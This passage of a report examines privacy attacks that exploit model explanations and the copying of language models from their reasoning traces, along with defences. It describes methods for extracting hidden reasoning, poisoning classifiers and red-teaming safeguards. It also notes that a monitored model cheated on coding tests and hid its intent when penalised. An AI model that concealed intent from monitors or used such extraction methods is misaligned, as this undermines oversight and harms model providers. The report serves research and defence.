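The variance in the loan example depends only on p. If the lender already returns p, an attacker who knows the formula learns nothing more from the gradient. Whether this is also true of larger models depends partly on how one measures the attack's success.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Given 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, an attack might identify 50 members with certainty and guess at random about everyone else. It would be right only 50.25 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but the attacker could ignore the guesses, and those 50 people would have lost their privacy. Another attack might be right 60 per cent of the time for members and non-members alike. Although it is more accurate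 overall, four in ten of the people it calls members are not, and the attacker cannot tell which.

Researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate at 1 or 0.1 per cent and report the true-positive rate at that point. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. Many also report the AUC, which is the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

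Averages also hide who is at risk. Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and records that are difficult for a model repeatedly leak more than typical ones. One attack they review, by Ma and colleagues, targets records that appear vulnerable. It identifies some people with high confidence but covers fewer people overall, so its true-positive rate means little without the share of records it attempted.

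### What explanations add to the model's outputs

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, applied the stricter measure to attacks on image classifiers. On four datasets, they compared an attack that used only the model's outputs with one that also used explanations from seven methods, including SHAP and LIME. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the first attack identified 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of members, depending on the dataset, and the second identified 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Explanations added almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to noise, because the variance of an explanation fluctuates so much from image to image that it reveals little about membership.

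*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) replaces the single cutoff on variance with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed variance if the record was in the training data with its probability if it was not. The paper reports that its attacks on fine-tuned image models were significantly more successful than earlier explanation-based attacks.

Liu and colleagues' attack instead uses the explanation to choose which pixels to alter. It starts with the highest-ranked pixels, alters progressively more, and records how the model's confidence falls. It does the same starting from the lowest-ranked pixels. Altering important pixels generally lowers the model's confidence more on images it was trained on, so a second classifier can learn to tell from these changes in confidence whether an image was in the training set.

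According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of members, several times the earlier figures. Unlike earlier attacks, it uses explanations as a guide and also queries the model about many versions of each image. Liu and colleagues tested a version that divides the image into segments and alters them without using any explanation, and it also improved substantially on older attacks. Much of the gain therefore came from the repeated queries. All seven explanation methods gave similar results although they work differently, which supports this conclusion.

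### Distance to the counterfactual

When a service returns only decisions, without probabilities, an attacker learns more from a counterfactual explanation. The distance from a record to its counterfactual approximates the record's distance to the decision boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that the attacker has the record and one counterfactual for it, and doesn't need the true outcome or the model's score.

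The simplest attack calls a record a member if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold. But some people are far from the boundary whatever data the lender used, so the stronger version compares each distance with those expected for non-members. The attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, generates counterfactuals from them and fits a log-normal distribution to the distances. If the median distance is 1.0 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.1, 99 per cent of non-members' distances are below 1.26. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual is 1.39 away, so the attacker calls the applicant a member, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

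Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on 5,000 records each. Each cell below gives the AUC of the stronger attack, followed by its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| How the service finds counterfactuals | Adult | HELOC | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, as in Wachter and colleagues | 0.499; 1.6% | 0.583; 1.4% | 0.505; 1.1% |
| Random search | 0.510; 1.0% | 0.503; 3.7% | 0.505; 1.6% |
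| Generated to resemble real data (C-CHVAE) | 0.507; 1.3% | 0.679; 5.1% | None found |

On the Adult and Diabetes data, the attack did little better than guessing. For random search on HELOC, the home-equity credit data, the conclusion depends on the measure. The AUC suggests no leak, but the attack identified almost four times as many members as guessing would. At the best result, 5.13 per cent, the attack would correctly identify about 257 of 5,000 members and wrongly flag 50 of 5,000 non-members, so 84 per cent of the people it flagged would be members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, that figure would fall to 36 per cent.

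The attack worked best with C-CHVAE, but there members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs. This is the opposite of what the theory behind the attack predicts, so Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the test. They attribute the result to C-CHVAE building counterfactuals with a generative model, which tends to produce examples near its own training data. An attacker would first have to find out which direction to test, for example on the shadow models.

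When Dissanayake and Dutta tried to copy a model from HELOC counterfactuals, C-CHVAE was also the method that helped them least. A lender that chose C-CHVAE to protect its model might therefore expose its past customers more, though the comparison is rough because the two teams trained different networks.

The number of features seems to matter most. On synthetic data, the attack improved as features were added, and on some of these datasets it beat attacks that used the true outcome and the model's loss. A larger neural network was no easier to attack with 50 features, but much easier with 150. The three real datasets have fewer than 50 features. But *Explanations Leak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of a membership inference attack on brain recordings (EEG) from 58 to 77 per cent. Accuracy alone does not measure how many people an attacker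 could identify with confidence.

### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations contain training data, so attackers can obtain it without a statistical attack. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) selected seven popular explanation methods whose output contains at least one unprocessed value from the training data. All seven allowed membership inference, and four let attackers extract training data, although success depended on the model type and dataset.

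Explanations by example expose personal data most directly, because they justify a decision by showing the most similar training records. Someone who submits a record that is in the data gets the same record back. Counterfactuals can also reveal training records. The program DiCE can restrict its counterfactuals to real records so that its advice is realistic. A lender that used this option might answer the applicant at (1, 2) with (2, 0.5), which would be the income and debt of an actual customer. Plots of a whole model carry a similar risk, since each ICE curve drawn from the training data shows the model's predictions for a real person.

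A released surrogate model can leak as well. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments by Naretto and colleagues in which global surrogates revealed more about membership than the models they explained. The leakage grew with the surrogate's overfitting and also tracked its fidelity. For example, if a lender fits a surrogate tree to its own customers and lets it grow too deep, the tree may contain a separate branch for incomes between 0.98 and 1.02 and debts between 1.97 and 2.03. The tree would be unlikely to learn such a narrow branch unless the data included somebody with almost exactly those figures. Once the lender has published the tree, anyone can examine it without sending a query, and the lender cannot take it back.

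### Recovering the applicant's own data

The person whose decision the service explains faces a different attack. Say the lender's report on our applicant gives the Shapley values, 2 for income and −6 for debt, but leaves out the income and debt themselves. Because the report looks harmless, the lender may pass it to an outside firm that checks the model for bias, or the applicant may post it online. Yet if the model is linear and the Shapley values ignore correlations, anyone who knows the weights wᵢ and the averages can work backwards from each value φᵢ to the applicant's figure xᵢ:

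xᵢ = φᵢ / wᵢ + average of feature i

If the weights are 2 and −3 and the averages are 0, the applicant's income is 2/2 = 1 and the debt is −6/−3 = 2. An attacker can learn the weights and averages by asking the service to explain two invented applicants, as in the copying attacks.

Shapley values that account for correlations give no more protection here. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the applicant's values are 0.25 and −4.25, and the attacker has two equations:

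1.25 · income − 0.5 · debt = 0.25
0.75 · income − 2.5 · debt = −4.25

The equations again have only one solution, (1, 2). According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that, for any linear regression, the input can be reconstructed exactly from exact Shapley values. For nonlinear models, their results varied with the model and the method used to solve for the input.

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tried two attacks on nonlinear models using the explanation tools of Google, Microsoft and IBM. In the first, the attacker submits a set of realistic records and trains a small neural network to reconstruct them from their explanations. The network then estimates a victim's data from the explanation the victim received.

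In the second attack, the attacker submits random inputs, so they don't need realistic records. They estimate each feature separately. To estimate the applicant's debt, they find the submissions in which debt received a Shapley value near −6 and average the debts in them. Under the lender's formula, those debts would all be close to 2. If the debts are spread too widely, the attack makes no estimate.

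With 100 queries, the first attack had an average error of about 10 per cent of a feature's range. The second produced estimates for 28 to 95 per cent of features, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 14 per cent. Luo and colleagues call the share of features estimated the success rate, though it includes inaccurate estimates. More queries reduced the errors only slightly. Random forests and boosted trees generally exposed fewer features than neural networks, which somewhat reduces the risk for lenders, who often use boosted trees.

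For a neural network trained on the Adult census data, the first attack had an average error of 7.7 per cent, against 19.3 per cent for guessing the values of a person drawn at random from the data. Always guessing the median would do better than a random draw, but its average error would still be at least half as large, or 9.7 per cent. The attack therefore beats any fixed guess. The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 18.8 per cent, little better than the random draw. Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so LIME may still be vulnerable to a different one.

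An explanation that shows which features drove a decision also reveals their values, which are easier to recover than those of other features. In a public credit card dataset, the values of three features strongly correlated with the model's output were recovered with errors of 5 to 6 per cent, while the error for a feature with almost no correlation was 28 per cent.

Luo and colleagues later found an error in the proof of a theorem that had motivated the first attack. They replaced the theorem with the observation that no two inputs in their experiments had produced the same explanation. The measured results did not depend on the theorem. They ran the attacks on models they had trained themselves, so the experiments show what a report could disclose but do not document any theft of customers' data. Some tools print the applicant's data next to the Shapley values, so anyone who obtains a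 leaked report can read the data without an attack.

Images can leak in a similar way. A saliency map has the same layout as the picture it explains, so it preserves some of the picture's shapes. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained networks to reconstruct images from a model's predictions, and adding explanations improved the reconstructions. Explanations helped even when the target model provided none, because the researchers could build a surrogate model and use its explanations instead.

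### Inferring race or sex

An attacker may want to learn only one sensitive fact about a person, such as their race or sex. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) examined whether attributions reveal it. The attacker collects explanations for people whose race or sex is known and trains a classifier to predict it from the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues report that, across four types of classifier, this worked better than using the model's output alone. The attack also worked when the sensitive attribute was excluded, because other features were correlated with it.

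The applicant at (1, 2) and another at (−2, 0) both score −5, so the attacker can't tell them apart by score. But their Shapley values, (2, −6) and (−4, 0), reveal that the second has a far lower income. If low incomes are more common among women in the lender's data, the attacker has some evidence about the second applicant's sex, even though the formula uses only income and debt. A lender that obeys the American ban on using sex and race in credit models can therefore still reveal information about both through its explanations.

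The accuracy of the inference depends on the strength of the correlation, and it will often be wrong about individuals. It may still help an honest investigator compare groups when their members' race is not recorded. Moderate accuracy may also be enough for someone who wants to single out people of one ethnicity.

### Finding a model's weak points

Explanations also show which features a model responds to, and people can use that knowledge to attack it. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading records to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

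Explanations help attackers evade a model mainly by saving them time. A gradient ranks all the features by their effect on the score in a single reply, while an attacker who sees only scores needs about one query per feature, as in the copying attacks. Quan and colleagues therefore describe explanations as a side channel, meaning that they leak information that helps people attack the system.

Shapley values are a rougher guide than gradients, because a large value does not guarantee that changing the feature further will have much effect. The attacker must also be able to change the feature without defeating their own purpose. For example, a malicious program must still work after its author disguises it.

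In lending, evasion can be hard to distinguish from following good advice. If an applicant who is told to reduce a debt pays it off, the risk of default probably falls, and the new decision is correct. Moving the debt into a relative's name for a week would improve the score by the same amount without changing the risk. The explanation is the same in both cases, so how much it helps evasion depends on whether the lender can verify the features it lists.

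Operators also cannot rely on explanations to expose an altered input. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which such inputs fooled both the neural network and the method that explained it.

Poisoning is a threat wherever a company trains models on data from outsiders. Severi and colleagues (2021) studied it in malware classifiers. The attacker tries to make the classifier associate an inconspicuous combination of features with harmless files, so that it later lets through a harmful file with the same combination. Attributions can help because they show which features the classifier relies on most, and therefore where a few poisoned files are likely to have the greatest effect.

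An attacker can do this even if the company publishes no explanations, by copying the classifier or training a similar one on public files and computing attributions from that model. The company's own explanations then give the attacker new information only to the extent that the two models rely on different features.

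## Copying language models from their reasoning traces

A credit model returns a score or a decision, so someone copying it has to infer how it reaches that result from many replies or from explanations. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can help a copier far more than the answer does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which hide their models' traces, accused competitors of trying to obtain them.

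### Teachers and students

Distillation trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance. Companies routinely distil their own models, but they call it adversarial distillation when someone distils another company's model without permission.

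A thief wants a copied credit model to make the same decisions as the original, so fidelity matters. A student language model doesn't have to repeat its teacher's sentences, so developers judge it by its scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and programming.

The student learns one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It receives the question and the teacher's text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training minimises

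−(1/T) · Σ ln p(tokenₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the teacher's text and p(tokenₜ) is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A short answer supplies a handful of these corrections, while a trace supplies thousands. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that displays its reasoning, wrote traces of about 6,100 tokens on average in the sample that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used for *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

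The content of a trace matters as well as its length. Suppose the lender gives its secret formula to a language model and has it work out each score. For the applicant at (1, 2), the answer −5 alone fits countless formulas, including income − 3 · debt. A trace that reads "twice the income is 2, three times the debt is 6, and 2 − 6 − 1 = −5" reveals the whole formula. A student model trained on such traces also learns a procedure that works for other applicants.

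Writing the steps down also lets a model solve hard problems. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it struggles to reach a correct conclusion before writing the intermediate steps. A student that sees only answers has to learn to produce them without those steps. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which tens of thousands of traces were enough to give students reasoning ability comparable to their teachers'.

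### Part of the calculation

The service computes gradients or Shapley values to explain a prediction, and deleting them would leave the prediction unchanged. A language model writes its trace before the answer, and each token becomes input for the next, so the trace is part of producing the answer as well as an account of it. If the lender's model wrote "three times the debt is 5" by mistake, it would probably go on to a score of −4.

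A company can stop publishing Shapley values without making its model less accurate, but if it stopped its model from writing reasoning traces, the model would get worse at hard problems. In practice, the company can only choose who reads the traces.

As the section on trust explained, the trace may also misdescribe how the teacher reached its answer. This is a serious problem for someone checking the model, but it matters less to someone copying it, because text that reliably leads a student to correct answers is useful for training even if that description is wrong.

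### From displayed reasoning to encrypted traces

DeepSeek-R1's traces are easy to collect, and public training sets such as OpenThoughts-114k contain large numbers of them. American companies have mostly chosen to show less. One early reason concerned monitoring models for misbehaviour and had little to do with copying. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a second model to read traces and catch misbehaviour such as cheating on programming tests. When they penalised "bad thoughts" in the traces, the model often went on misbehaving but hid its intent. They therefore advised developers to leave traces unrestricted, and noted that raw traces might then be unfit for customers, who could instead be shown a summary written by a separate model.

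By late 2025, Ding and colleagues described showing only a summary of the reasoning trace, or no trace at all, as a common protection against distillation. Zhang and colleagues found that the median summary from GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model released in 2026, had about 592 tokens, and that the hidden traces were typically about four times as long as their summaries. The service still reports the number of hidden tokens because customers pay for them.

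Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that providers also send encrypted traces to the customer's software, which returns them with each later request so the provider doesn't have to store them. Independent researchers nevertheless got models to reproduce hidden reasoning as readable text at least twice in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed the weakness behind the second case on 23 October.

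### OpenAI's comparison of two students

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI on 20 November 2026, reports an experiment on how much a copier gains from the exact trace when the summary is already available. OpenAI had a teacher model carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained students on the records, each starting from the same pretrained model. One student received the final responses, the summaries and the model's exchanges with software tools, which are what customers normally see. The other received the exact traces.

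OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for correct results. It tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks before and after this training, with different limits on how many tokens they could use. The figures below come from a Japanese news report on the study, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The largest limit was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count.

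| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Token limit | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Because the students differed only in the reasoning they received, the gaps between their scores measure marginal leakage. After reinforcement learning, exact traces raised the student's score by 9.8 points on ExploitBench and 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro at the largest token limit, but lowered it by 4.4 points on ExploitBench at the small limit. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* also reports that, after this training, the student with exact traces led only at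 the largest limit tested. That student may have learned to reason at length and then run out of tokens at smaller limits.

OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The table supports this for a copier who can do long runs, but it also shows that reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student with summaries by 29.1 points, to 17.3 points above what the student with exact traces had scored before reinforcement learning. A competitor able to do its own reinforcement learning can therefore make up for much of what it would have gained from a hidden trace, although the student with exact traces stayed ahead at the largest limit.

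Neither student came near the strongest models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes found that leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent. The comparison with the student's 36.0 per cent is rough because the institutes may have used different settings from OpenAI.

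OpenAI ran the experiment itself, on one student model, and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It says it will continue the experiments with other student models and training procedures.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, American companies made their first large accusations of model copying that year. Google described a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was copying American models by disguised methods, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said Moonshot had later tried to reconstruct Claude's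 reasoning traces.

Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In Moonshot's case, it said the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The post describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check it.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 attributed seven distillation campaigns to laboratories based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tom's Hardware says the report alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. An article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), also reports allegations that people who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers, and that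 Moonshot kept some of the conversations to train a reasoning model.

On 30 September, OpenAI made a separate allegation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had noticed attempts to extract hidden reasoning in early July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. That is only about four each, so a company that checks accounts one by one may not notice them. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company eventually linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and stopped it by 28 July.

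OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the post gives no technical evidence for the attribution and that OpenAI declined to provide any "for security reasons". OpenAI did not disclose how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

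Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said then that it was "too early" to judge whether the Chinese company had copied OpenAI's models in this way. Moonshot's denial came before both September publications, so it doesn't address their specific claims.

Independent researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. They asked several models 90 questions. They also gave openly available models the first few words of hidden reasoning traces from American models and compared what followed. The Indian Express reports that, for certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking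 Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude.

The researchers said that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi might, for example, have picked up the same habits from public text that Claude or GPT had written. The DeepSeek result doesn't rule out distillation either, because a student model trained only on a teacher's answers may not reproduce the style of the teacher's hidden reasoning. Moonshot's training records would be much stronger evidence either way.

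### How the companies protect traces

OpenAI now trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and runs classifiers on both the requests and the replies. It also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

To test the newer protections, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own models, giving the attackers only the information an outside customer would have. The attackers adapted to the replies they received. Their attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

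If each attack yielded at most one trace, collecting 10,000 traces from earlier prompts would take about 18,500 attempts at a success rate of 54.0 per cent and 5 million at 0.2 per cent. The lower rate would make a campaign much more expensive and easier to notice. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the tests, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the safeguards. They also cover only the kinds of attack that the six models tried. OpenAI's August changes did not cover the weakness it fixed in October.

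Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers obtained in actual campaigns by around 90 to 99 per cent. This figure does not include campaigns that Anthropic failed to detect. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited the result and that attackers may have moved to other providers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also accused Z.ai, another Chinese developer, of trying to distil Claude, and that Z.ai did not immediately respond.

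Measures against copying also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, and since September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. OpenAI published no error rate. With GPT-6.2, its service discards hidden reasoning whenever a developer's program edits an earlier part of the conversation, for instance to shorten it. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and sometimes produces a worse answer.

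### Rewriting the trace

A provider could also publish traces that people can read but student models learn little from. Ding and colleagues built a method for this, called PART, which rewrites traces in two steps.

PART first removes the phrases in which a model seems to talk to itself, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These matter in training because a student learns most from the tokens it predicts badly. The squared size of the correction for one token is

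Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p

where pᵢ runs over the student's probabilities for all possible tokens and p is its probability for the token the teacher wrote. With only two possible tokens, the result is 0.02 if the student gave the right one a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 if it gave it 0.1. Ding and colleagues found that students assign persistently low probabilities to "Hmm" and "Wait", so these words have a large influence on training although they tell a reader almost nothing about the problem.

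In the second step, PART moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. The lender's trace would become "The score is −5, because twice the income is 2, three times the debt is 6, and 2 − 6 − 1 = −5". A person can follow this as easily as a theorem stated before its proof, but a student model trained on it learns to write −5 before doing the calculation.

Other researchers had already disrupted training by shuffling steps, deleting them or inserting irrelevant ones. Ding and colleagues object that such changes make a trace very hard for people to read. If the provider deleted the key sentence "three times the debt is 6", for example, both the student model and a customer checking the result would lose the most important step.

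PART preserves most of a trace's original text. The researchers found close matches for 91 per cent of the pieces of the originals in the rewritten traces, against 18 per cent in summaries. Most of the 31 people asked to compare versions of the same trace thought PART's version was about as informative as the original, and they clearly preferred it to a summary. A small language model does the rewriting and adds about 4 per cent to the computation.

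Rewriting the traces has a modest effect on students. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 per cent after training on original traces and 46.88 per cent after training on rewritten ones, a difference of about two problems. A copier might accept a student that still solves 14 of the 30. A copier could also try to reverse the changes by having another language model put the conclusions back after the steps.

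### Copying without the trace

Zhang and colleagues showed that a copier may not need the real trace. They trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, the summary, then used this invented reasoning to train student models. One student, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, scored 52.4 per cent on MATH500, a test of competition mathematics, after training on reasoning invented for GPT-5.4 mini's answers. It scored 16.4 per cent after training on the answers and summaries alone.

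That gap probably overstates how much the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini. The model that invented the reasoning had learned to do so from DeepSeek-R1's public traces, so some of the student's skill may have come from those traces. Training on answers alone can also lower a student's score, as it did for another student in the paper, which fell from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent on MATH500.

A second comparison comes closer to measuring the leak. The researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker model and tested a student on JEEBench, a set of problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The student scored 19.7 per cent after training on the weak model's own traces, and 31.6 per cent after training on reasoning invented, with the weak model's help, for GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The visible output of GPT-5.4 mini therefore seems to have contributed something that the weak model could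 not supply.

This result also affects how to read OpenAI's experiment, which compared exact traces with summaries as customers see them. A determined copier could first expand the summaries into full reasoning, so the advantage of the exact trace over the best attack on visible output may be smaller than 9.8 points. LIME's apparent contribution to copying shrank in a similar way once Magara and colleagues gave the attacker a better search. Nobody has yet tested expanding summaries on long cybersecurity tasks, where a convincing trace may be much harder to invent than for a mathematics problem.

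The same difficulty applies to PART. Its rewritten traces contain far more information than the summaries that Zhang and colleagues started from. The example of invented reasoning in their paper even includes "Hmm" and "Wait", the phrases that PART removes.

### Disputes over hiding and copying

Customers who can't see a trace have one less way to check the model. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026), a software developer, objects that users pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to follow what a model does in long automated tasks. O'Shei accepts that a trace is not always reliable but calls it "often the first indicator that an autonomous process is going astray". A developer who sees the warning in time can stop the model before it does damage such as deleting a database.

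OpenAI's 2025 research supports this objection, since its monitor read raw traces and caught cheating. The company can still read them, but customers and outside researchers see only a summary, which may leave out the evidence. Hidden traces also make the companies' accusations harder to check. For example, the researchers who compared Kimi K3 with Claude needed some of Claude's hidden reasoning to do so.

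There are reasons besides competition to keep reasoning traces secret. A trace may repeat a customer's private information or the confidential instructions that another business gave the model. The researchers from Tübingen and their colleagues reported retrieving passwords and access keys from hidden reasoning in their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that a student model can acquire dangerous skills without the safeguards that make the teacher model refuse harmful requests. The government institutes that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, although this doesn't show that it acquired the ability by distillation.

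Some developers regard distillation as normal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which releases open models, wrote that distillation "is an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works". He warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general, but objects to competitors using it covertly and against its terms.

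The law doesn't clearly settle when distillation becomes theft. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that companies and universities widely train models on the output of American ones. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. It also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. American officials say that covert, industrial-scale campaigns can amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

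## Limiting what explanations disclose while still explaining

A company can hide a language model's reasoning and still deliver the answer the customer paid for, but a lender has less freedom because the law entitles rejected applicants to reasons. The lender has to decide how much detail to give, and to whom, without exposing its model, its past customers or the applicants.

### Five routes to an explanation

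The right defence depends on how an attacker gets hold of the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues found five routes in the attacks they reviewed.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | What helps | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the service for it | Coarser explanations, limits on queries | Whatever the predictions reveal |
| Works it out from predictions | Limits on predictions as well | Whatever the permitted predictions reveal |
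| Obtains a report about someone else | Access rules, encryption, early deletion | Reports that people share themselves |
| Has inside access to the model or its training | Fewer people with access, logs of what they do | Misuse by authorised staff |
| Downloads a published summary, such as a surrogate tree | Tests before publication | Everything in it, permanently |

Switching off explanations stops only the attacks that use them directly. An attacker can still estimate gradients from precise scores, or generate explanations from a copy of the model. Some attacks by insiders don't need customer-facing explanations either. One such attack, which requires access to the training process, measures how strongly a training record influenced the model's prediction about that same record.

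A defence also has to match what the company wants to protect. Encrypting stored reports keeps a thief from recovering an applicant's income and debt, but it doesn't stop a customer from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues therefore consider the label "privacy-preserving" too broad unless the developer states what is protected and against which route of attack.

### Differentially private training

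Differential privacy protects training records by limiting the effect that any one of them can have on the finished model. Let A be a training method that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the lender is almost equally likely to end up with a given model whether or not a particular customer's record was in the data. The usual method, DP-SGD, adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. At each step it calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total.

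Training a model with differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, including future ones. An attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε at 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27 per cent of members. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel, Shokri and Zick with pointing out that explanations computed from the private model alone can't weaken this guarantee. An explanation that also uses private records, such as a background sample for SHAP, needs separate protection.

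The guarantee doesn't cover the loan applicant at (1, 2), whose record was never in the training data. If private training produced the weights 2 and −3, the applicant's Shapley values would still be (2, −6), and anyone who knew the weights and averages could still calculate the applicant's income and debt. The guarantee also doesn't protect the model, because noise during training affects which formula the lender gets, but one score and one gradient still reveal that formula.

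Oksuz and colleagues report that private training at practical settings can substantially damage both predictions and explanations, and that moving the decision boundary can make advice to rejected applicants harder to follow. A larger ε reduces the damage but weakens the guarantee. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) used values between 8 and 10 for image classifiers, and the models still lost 2.5 to 10 per cent of their utility. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the formula's limit on the true-positive rate is above 100 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so it rules out nothing there. A company using such a setting has to measure how much protection it gets.

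### Clipping, masking and noise

DeepLeak changes the explanation and leaves the model as it is. It clips extreme attributions, sets weak ones to zero and adds random noise. If the lender clipped the Shapley values (2, −6) at 4, they would become (2, −4). Setting values below 2.5 in magnitude to zero would then give (0, −4), and adding noise might give (0.3, −4.4). The applicant could still see that debt was the main reason for the refusal.

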